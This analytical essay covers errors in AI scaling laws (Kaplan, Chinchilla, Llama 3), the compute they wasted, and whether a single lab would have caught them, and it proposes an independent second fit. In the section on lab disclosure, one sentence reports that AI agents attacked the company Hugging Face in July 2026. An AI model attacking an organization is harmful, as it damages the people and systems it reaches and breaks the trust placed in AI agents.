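### A smaller error at a larger budget

A modern error can waste more compute than an older one even if it wastes a smaller share of the training budget. Czech's team estimated the waste for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta had chosen the model's size with Approach 2, which fits parabolas and gives biased estimates when the grid of tested models misses the optimum.

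To measure the effect, the team read the individual test runs off Meta's graph, as Epoch AI had done with DeepMind's. It fitted them with both Approach 2 and Approach 3, then compared the results at Llama 3's full budget. The token count from Approach 2 was about 60 percent higher than from Approach 3, which made the recommended model too small by the same factor. The wasted compute came to 6.5 percent of the budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million (roughly 2 to 13 percent of the budget).

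A 6.5 percent loss of compute is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the compute used to train GPT-3. It is also more than two and a half times the compute wasted in training GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG combined, calculated with Epoch AI's constants.

The dollar figure assumes that Meta paid $2 an hour for each H100, the Nvidia chip used for training, and ran it at half its peak speed. At that price, $1.4 million buys 700,000 hours, so each chip would have to perform about 9.8 × 10^14 operations per second, which is close to its full rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic at half speed, the wasted compute would cost about $2.8 million. The 6.5 percent figure doesn't depend on the chip's speed or price.

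Three further results from Czech's team show how much the waste depends on the data and the model:

- In a simulation based on Llama 3's fitted formula, with a grid that drifted to three times the best token count, the loss was only 0.2 percent, or $39,000. The flaws in Meta's real test data therefore mattered much more than this simulated one.
- Simulations of two models that handle more than text gave losses of 8.0 and 10.1 percent at the same budget. One model combines audio with text, and the other is a sparse multimodal model. Their α and β differ more than those of text models, which makes Approach 2's parabolas less accurate.
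- When the team applied Approach 2 to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, the loss at Chinchilla's budget was 37.9 percent. Filtering out off-center points and weakly curved budgets reduced it to 12.5 percent.

The 37.9 percent is what an outsider could lose by running Approach 2 on the reconstructed data without filtering it. DeepMind did not lose this compute, because it chose Chinchilla's size from its own fits to its full data.

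Czech's team measures all these losses against Approach 3 and assumes that DeepMind's formula is correct. If model size and data interact, as Videau and colleagues argue, the best split for Llama 3 could be different, which would change the 6.5 percent figure.

### Costs after training

Deadweight compute loss covers training only, but a model that many people use may need more compute after training than during it. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss within a fixed training budget. Developers often deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes less compute to run.

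An oversized model also wastes compute when it is used. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, while the 41-billion-parameter model with the same predicted loss needs 8.2 × 10^10. After about 460 billion tokens of use, the extra compute would equal the 1.23 × 10^23 FLOP wasted in training. Megatron-Turing NLG needs about ten times as much compute to run as the smaller model that would match it. Hoffmann and colleagues made the same argument for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size and therefore needs less memory and compute to run or fine-tune.

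Savings during use may justify some or all of the compute wasted in training an undersized model. To match GPT-3's predicted loss with only 20 billion parameters, a lab would have to train on 2.05 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's constants. That takes 2.47 × 10^23 FLOP, 29 percent more than the minimum needed to reach the same loss, so the deadweight compute loss is 22 percent. But the smaller model uses 4.2 × 10^10 fewer operations than the compute-optimal model on every token it processes. These savings offset the extra training compute after 1.3 trillion tokens of use, and beyond that the smaller model uses less compute in total.

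The 20-billion-parameter model would also have taken less compute to train than GPT-3 did. Saving compute at inference can therefore be a reason to train a model smaller than the training optimum, but not to train one as oversized as GPT-3.

The Llama 3 error made the recommended model too small. A model 1.6 times smaller takes about 38 percent less compute per token to run, so Meta may have recovered some or all of the 6.5 percent when running it. The estimate from Czech's team doesn't include this reduction.

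According to Czech's team, developers usually overtrain their small and medium production models deliberately, but often still train the largest model in a family near the compute optimum. An error in a compute-optimal law therefore wastes the most compute on these largest models, which also have the largest training budgets.

### What the lost compute would have bought

Wasting a large share of the compute can make only a small difference to the loss. GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.009, and an optimal split of its budget would have lowered it to 1.992, a drop of less than 1 percent. By this formula, the Kaplan rule wastes 91 percent of a budget of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, yet its predicted loss is 1.890, compared with 1.864 for the optimal split. As the loss approaches the floor E, even a tiny improvement takes a lot of compute. Czech's team notes that with a large enough budget, every reasonable split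 gives almost the same loss.

Small differences in loss can still matter to users. The gap of 0.026 between 1.890 and 1.864 is about what Epoch AI's constants predict between Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam questions, though some of that gain came from its better optimizer and other changes. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Chinchilla answered 43.6 percent of questions correctly when given no examples, compared with 29.5 percent for Gopher.

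Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher was uneven. It did worse in four MMLU subjects: college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios. On a test of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, its accuracy was 8.3 points higher than Gopher's for female pronouns but only 3.2 points higher for male ones. An automatic classifier gave the two models' unprompted text similar average toxicity scores, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. A lab interested mainly in mathematics or toxicity would have gained little from the better split, regardless of the compute saving calculated from the formula.

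Counting only training compute also leaves out other things a lab pays for. Gundlach's team points out that some advances make training more stable, or reduce its time and energy use, without changing the number of operations. Likewise, a very large model can be less stable to train, or take more time and energy, for the same number of operations. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the race to build such models led to substantial engineering innovation, so some of the compute wasted on GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG may have helped labs learn to train at that scale. Nobody has put a value on that experience, and deadweight compute loss counts it as zero.

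## Judging whether a single organization would have found the errors

OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft working with Nvidia built the largest language models discussed so far. Suppose they had been one organization with their combined staff and compute, one scaling team and one codebase, and that nobody had published anything about scaling. If the team had fitted a size exponent of 0.73 in January 2020, as OpenAI's did, how long would the organization have kept using it? If it had later run something like the Chinchilla study, would anyone have noticed that the third estimate was wrong?

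Nobody can run this experiment, but the history contains partial versions of it, in which a lab checked its own work or failed to.

An insider could have gathered all the evidence that exposed the errors. DeepMind overturned the Kaplan rule with training runs of different lengths, which OpenAI could have done too. Porian's team found the causes of the error using small models. Epoch AI read losses off a graph only because it lacked the original values, which DeepMind had. But a single organization might have lacked someone with a reason to look for errors and enough independence from the original result to doubt it.

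### How an error could surface from the inside

The most obvious sign of an error in a scaling law is a large model that does worse than the law predicted. With GPT-3, Brown and colleagues reported that the 2020 power law for loss against compute held for another two orders of magnitude, with only small deviations. This was weak evidence about how to split compute between model size and data, because even the best split would have lowered GPT-3's loss by less than 1 percent.

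An organization that kept following the rule would eventually have seen smaller gains than it expected. By OpenAI's law, the extra compute in Megatron-Turing NLG should have lowered its loss by about 0.05 compared with Gopher's, but Epoch AI's constants give a drop of only 0.005. A team that owned both models would have noticed the shortfall but could easily have misread the cause. Even with the best split of compute between model size and data at both budgets, the loss would have fallen by only 0.015, because Epoch AI's formula includes a floor that OpenAI's curve lacks. The missing floor accounts for about four fifths of the shortfall. The team might have concluded that models had little left to learn from text, much as nostalgebraist did in 2020.

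Large runs also go wrong for reasons unrelated to scaling laws. The podcaster Dwarkesh relays several second-hand accounts in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*. In one, GPT-4's training began badly because OpenAI added up values from many chips in a 16-bit number format. A running total of ones in that format gets stuck at 2,048 (Dwarkesh puts the limit at 1,024), so a sum of many small values can come out far too low. In another, which Dwarkesh labels a rumor, Llama 4 disappointed because its method of assigning tokens to experts let information from later tokens leak to earlier ones during training. Dwarkesh's contact expected each increase in scale to bring new faults of this kind.

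Beren, a blogger who has trained models, writes that scaling succeeds only if the training objective, data, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure all work. After a bad run, an engineer has good reason to suspect any of these before doubting a scaling exponent that has fitted every small model.

A second internal team could catch what the first one missed, provided the two work separately. Arthur Mensch, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper and co-founder of the French developer Mistral, was asked about this kind of separation on the podcast 20VC. He said that teams still have to share infrastructure, a code base and findings, and that a common framework for optimization, data and training is useful. But sharing code also spreads any mistakes in it. A second team that reused DeepMind's fitting code would have averaged the loss, stopped the fit early and arrived at much the same wrong constants.

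OpenAI's October 2020 study of images, video and mathematics was close to a second fit of the scaling laws by the same organization. It seemed to confirm the Kaplan rule only because it repeated the first fit's faults.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two groups that worked further apart, and one of them, DeepMind, found the error. The finding either came too late for PaLM, the other group's model, or did not change its design.

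The two groups have since merged. According to StationLM's summary of an interview with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, a merger of efforts with Google Brain created the Gemini project. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, another interview summary, describes an effort of about 200 researchers. The head of pre-training is Sebastian Borgeaud, who acknowledged the Chinchilla bug in 2024. Google may have other checks, but the two groups no longer work separately as they did in 2022.

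A lab may also find an error when it changes its tools, which labs often do as they grow. In *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same stack as GPT-4. But changing a tool exposes only the errors that depended on the old one. If DeepMind had rerun Approach 3 with a stricter stopping rule, the constants would have changed immediately. A new optimizer would not have corrected OpenAI's omission of the last layer from its compute count. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary would have increased the effect of that omission and shifted the exponent, but someone would have had to repeat the whole scaling study to see the shift.

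### What insiders missed

Diogo Almeida worked on optimizing large models at OpenAI while the Kaplan rule was current. In July 2026 he published a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn covered it under a headline about OpenAI's collapse, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*. According to that article, Almeida opens by saying that the first scaling law was wrong because of a bug, and admits that he missed it because the learning-rate curve looked like a deliberate choice. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, an essay critical of the viral coverage, also reports the admission and adds that Almeida wants a corrective note on the 2020 paper.

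Wallstreetcn also reports that Almeida and others at OpenAI had a vague sense that something was off. If they did, their doubts never led to a published test. However, the site is unreliable on its own. It describes the error as a three-step deception of the whole industry. It also claims that experiments found French models reach a given level of grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones, but *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traced that claim to a reader's comment under a blog post. Almeida's admission is more credible than the rest because both accounts include it and it reflects badly on him.

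Almeida's diagnosis, as Wallstreetcn relays it, is less convincing. He blames the fixed schedule of about 130 billion tokens and the cosine decay of the learning rate, and he rejects the explanation based on parameter counts that Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI researcher, had discussed in a recent review. Porian and colleagues had tested the decay two years earlier and found that it moved the exponent by only 0.03. Almeida would be partly right if he also meant the warmup, which is part of the schedule and did distort the result. Otherwise, a specialist who was at OpenAI at the time still blames a setting that experiments had found to have little effect.

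One sentence in the 2020 paper may have discouraged colleagues from looking for problems with the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that results at convergence were "largely independent of learning rate schedule". This claim applied only to models trained until their loss levels off. Compute-optimal models stop well before then, so it did not cover the runs that mattered most for the rule. A reader who missed the words "at convergence" could have thought that OpenAI had already ruled out problems with the schedule.

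Shared beliefs may also have delayed a correction, though this is a guess. In *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, Roose describes "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which Dario Amodei wrote while at OpenAI and never published outside it. Several early employees told Roose that it had convinced them that scale mattered more than they had thought. Amodei was later a co-author of the Kaplan paper. Staff who already believed in scale had little reason to suspect a rule that favored large models. But Amodei's essay also lists enough experience, meaning training, among the conditions for success, so it does not imply an exponent of 0.73.

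Chinchilla is a clearer example because the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. For two years, DeepMind's researchers had the losses, the fitting code and a table in their appendix that showed the inconsistency. Borgeaud acknowledged the bug three days after Epoch AI posted its refit, so they needed days at most to find it once they had a reason to examine the code. Someone at DeepMind may have found the mistake earlier and kept quiet, but there is no public sign of it.

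### What a merged organization would have had in its favor

DeepMind's record also suggests that a single organization could have found the errors. Some of Gopher's designers helped to show that its design was wrong, so a lab can overturn its own practice, even an expensive one. The comparison is imperfect because the scaling rule behind that design had come from a competitor. If the two labs had been one organization, the people who had fitted the rule's exponent would have been on the only team able to challenge it.

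A merged organization would also have had the raw data, so an insider could have refitted the formula in an afternoon and traced the error to a single line of code.

This advantage applies to Approach 3 but hardly to the Kaplan rule. The four developers' combined records would have included many large models trained on roughly 300 billion tokens but few trained on much more. Refitting those runs could not have shown the effect of more text. The organization would have had to train new models on more text, as DeepMind did.

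The real labs were also less independent than they might seem. For two years after OpenAI published its rule, DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft with Nvidia all followed it and built models with far too many parameters for their data, so they provided less checking than their number suggests. The evidence does not support the stronger claim in *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* that any team running the study under 2020's conditions would have got the same biased curve. Porian and colleagues got that curve by copying particular choices that OpenAI had made. Another team in 2020 could have chosen differently without any new knowledge, and DeepMind's team, unlike OpenAI, counted embeddings in its own study.

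### Whether rivalry or publication did the correcting

In both arguments so far, the number of labs is what matters. A third view is that publication corrects errors and competition between labs adds little.

Most of the history fits this view. Of the seven errors whose duration can be measured, a rival developer of flagship models corrected only one, the Kaplan rule. Pearce and Song worked from DeepMind's published work, as did Epoch AI's team, and neither group was trying to build a better large model than the lab it checked. Even DeepMind needed OpenAI's paper, which supplied the exponent it tested and the formula it used to calculate the larger model's size in its test at 10^21 FLOP.

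The count is biased, though, because it omits errors in unpublished laws and corrections that labs made in private. The one correction from a rival lab was the most expensive to make and saved the most compute. A university could find the error in the Kaplan rule with small models, but none could have afforded to confirm it by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Publication also caused some of the harm, because it was how the other labs learned of the Kaplan rule. If OpenAI had kept its exponent secret, DeepMind might never have built Gopher so large. But unless DeepMind had happened to publish a result that contradicted the secret rule, OpenAI would have missed the correction and kept its error for longer.

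If the third view is right, several rival labs that publish nothing are hardly more likely to catch errors than one organization, and a single organization that released the data from its training runs would keep many of the checks that worked in 2024. The practical issue is then how much labs still disclose.

Some developers still publish enough detail for outsiders to dispute their findings, as Meta's researchers did with their coupled formula in August 2026. At other labs, much of what outsiders learn about scaling comes from remarks and selected charts. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* draws its evidence for a new kind of scaling at OpenAI, in which many AI agents work on one task, largely from interviews with the researcher Noam Brown. In June 2025 Brown said that the field had been somewhat misguided about such systems, but would not explain in detail.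 After agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he gave more detail, saying that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to reach objectives together. Outsiders can learn from this description, but it doesn't include the data they would need to fit a scaling law themselves.

t3n's *Sorge vor Kontrollverlust* (2026), a German news report, notes that AI companies mostly treat the true state of their systems as a strict secret, and that OpenAI has now released internal measurements of this kind for the first time, in an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is more openness than before, but of a different sort from what a checker needs. Testing a law for the split between size and data takes the parameters, tokens and final loss of individual runs.

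Even people who write about scaling laws may not know how much labs rely on them. In a short introduction, the blogger Goldstein says the laws have "supposedly" become important in planning training runs, emphasizes the word, and admits to having no direct knowledge.

### A simple model of the delay

A small calculation shows what each side of the argument has to assume. Suppose that each team discovers an error at a constant average rate λ, so that a team working alone takes 1/λ months on average. A share c of that rate comes from events that would alert every team at once, such as a clue in a paper they have all read. The remaining share, 1 − c, comes from each team's own experiments and doubts. With k teams, the combined rate of discovery is

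cλ + k(1 − c)λ

and one team alone takes, on average,

k − (k − 1)c

times as long as the k teams together. If the teams are fully independent, c is 0, and k teams need 1/k of the time that one needs. If they are fully correlated, c is 1, and extra teams gain nothing.

The Kaplan rule lasted 26 months before DeepMind corrected it. If that was the average time for four labs to find such an error, a single lab would have taken between 26 and 104 months.

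The next table shows the cost of the extra delay for every $1 billion the organization spends each year on training runs that follow the faulty law. It uses two of the waste figures calculated earlier, 39 percent for GPT-3 and 6.5 percent for Llama 3.

| Shared part of the discovery rate (c) | One team's expected delay | Extra cost at 39% waste | Extra cost at 6.5% waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 months | $0 | $0 |
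| 0.9 | 34 months | $0.25 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 0.5 | 65 months | $1.3 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 0 | 104 months | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |

The sums in 2020 were far smaller. One set of reading notes on the Kaplan paper lists GPT-3's training cost as $4.6 million, with no derivation. A field that trained ten such models a year and wasted 39 percent of the compute would have lost about $117 million over the longest extra delay, 78 months.

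But neither spending nor waste stays constant. If spending had doubled every year from January 2020, its rate would have been about 90 times higher by the end of those 78 months, and the share wasted under the Kaplan rule also grows with compute. An organization whose bills rose that fast would presumably have looked harder for savings, an effect the model doesn't include.

If a shared belief makes every team slower to doubt the rule, but each team still has its own chance of doing so, then λ is lower for all of them and four teams are still four times as fast as one. The fact that the labs copied one another therefore doesn't settle c. The gain disappears only if the labs would all have noticed the error at the same moment and for the same reason. DeepMind corrected the rule while the other three developers had published no challenge to it, which suggests that c was below 1 but doesn't show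 how far below.

The choice of four teams is also debatable. Google and DeepMind had the same owner, and counting them as one team lowers the upper limit from 104 months to 78. Counting other groups that could have run a small scaling study would raise it.

A more serious problem is that the model treats the merged organization as one team that searches no faster than any one of the original four, even though it has all their staff. If its rate of discovery rises in proportion to its people and compute, the merger causes no delay. It could even have found an error like the one in Approach 3 faster than the real labs did, because a checker mainly needed the raw data and code. The figure could therefore have been lower than the model's minimum of 26 months.

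The table also rests on a single delay of 26 months. If errors are found at a constant rate, as the model assumes, the 90 percent confidence interval for the true average delay runs from about 9 months to 42 years. Multiplying by up to four for a single team raises the upper end to nearly 170 years. The table therefore shows how the conclusion depends on c but is useless as a forecast. Adding the other corrected errors would narrow the range somewhat, but different kinds of people found them by different methods, and the sample would still leave out errors that nobody has found.

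### What an internal second fit would need

Checking would have taken little compute, so compute does not explain why the four developers failed to check. All the experiments that Porian and colleagues ran took about 1 percent of GPT-3's training compute, or 2.5 percent of the compute that GPT-3's split wasted. If a second fit uses 1 percent of the compute of the run it informs and would certainly catch a fault, it saves compute on average when the chance of a GPT-3-sized error is above about 2.6 percent. For an error that wastes 6.5 percent, the chance has to be above 15 percent. In hindsight, both errors in this history were large enough to justify a second fit, and a lab about to train its largest model could justify one in advance. How much the lab gains from the second fit depends on how it sets it up.

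The second team should write its own code for counting parameters and compute and for fitting the curve. It can compare its code with the first team's before anyone trains a model. If only one of two programs had counted the last layer, their counts for the smallest model in Porian's study would have differed by a factor of 16. To test the fitting code, both teams can generate artificial losses from known constants, over a realistic range of sizes and with realistic noise, and check whether each program recovers the constants. DeepMind's averaged objective would probably fail this test from at least some starting points.

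Mensch's remarks illustrate why separate staff matter. Labs share findings to save time, but a second team that already knows the first team's exponent will be tempted to treat any other answer as its own mistake and keep debugging until the two agree. The second team should record its estimate before seeing the first team's, and someone other than the head of the scaling team should receive both estimates.

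Using AI agents as the second team would not automatically solve this. Understanding AI warns that swarms of agents may be prone to groupthink. A thousand copies of one model reading the same codebase could easily all misread it in the same way. In that case, c is close to 1 and the thousand copies count as little more than one checker.

The second team also needs the raw record of every run, including any that the first team left out: the loss throughout training, the settings, and the number of tokens processed. This record would have been enough to expose the fault in Approach 3 but not the one in the Kaplan rule, because the long warmup was part of the runs and no reanalysis could remove it. So the second team also needs some compute of its own and permission to change settings that the first team regards as settled.

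If the two fits still disagree, the organization has to train both recommended models at equal compute and compare them. The difference is harder to detect with less compute. If the Kaplan rule is scaled down from GPT-3 to 10^22 FLOP, the model it recommends and the one that Epoch AI's constants recommend differ by only 0.004 in predicted loss. If repeated runs of the same model typically varied by 0.005, the team would need about a dozen runs of each model to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. At GPT-3's compute, the predicted gap is 0.016, and one run of each would probably be enough.

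DeepMind had to train only one new model for its large comparison, because it had already trained Gopher. Any lab with a flagship model can do the same by training its next one with equal compute but the rival split between model size and training data, and the test also produces a usable model. The lab should keep the rest of the training the same, which DeepMind did not do. If some changes are too valuable to leave out, the lab can train a few smaller pairs of models with and without them to at least show how much of the difference they explain.
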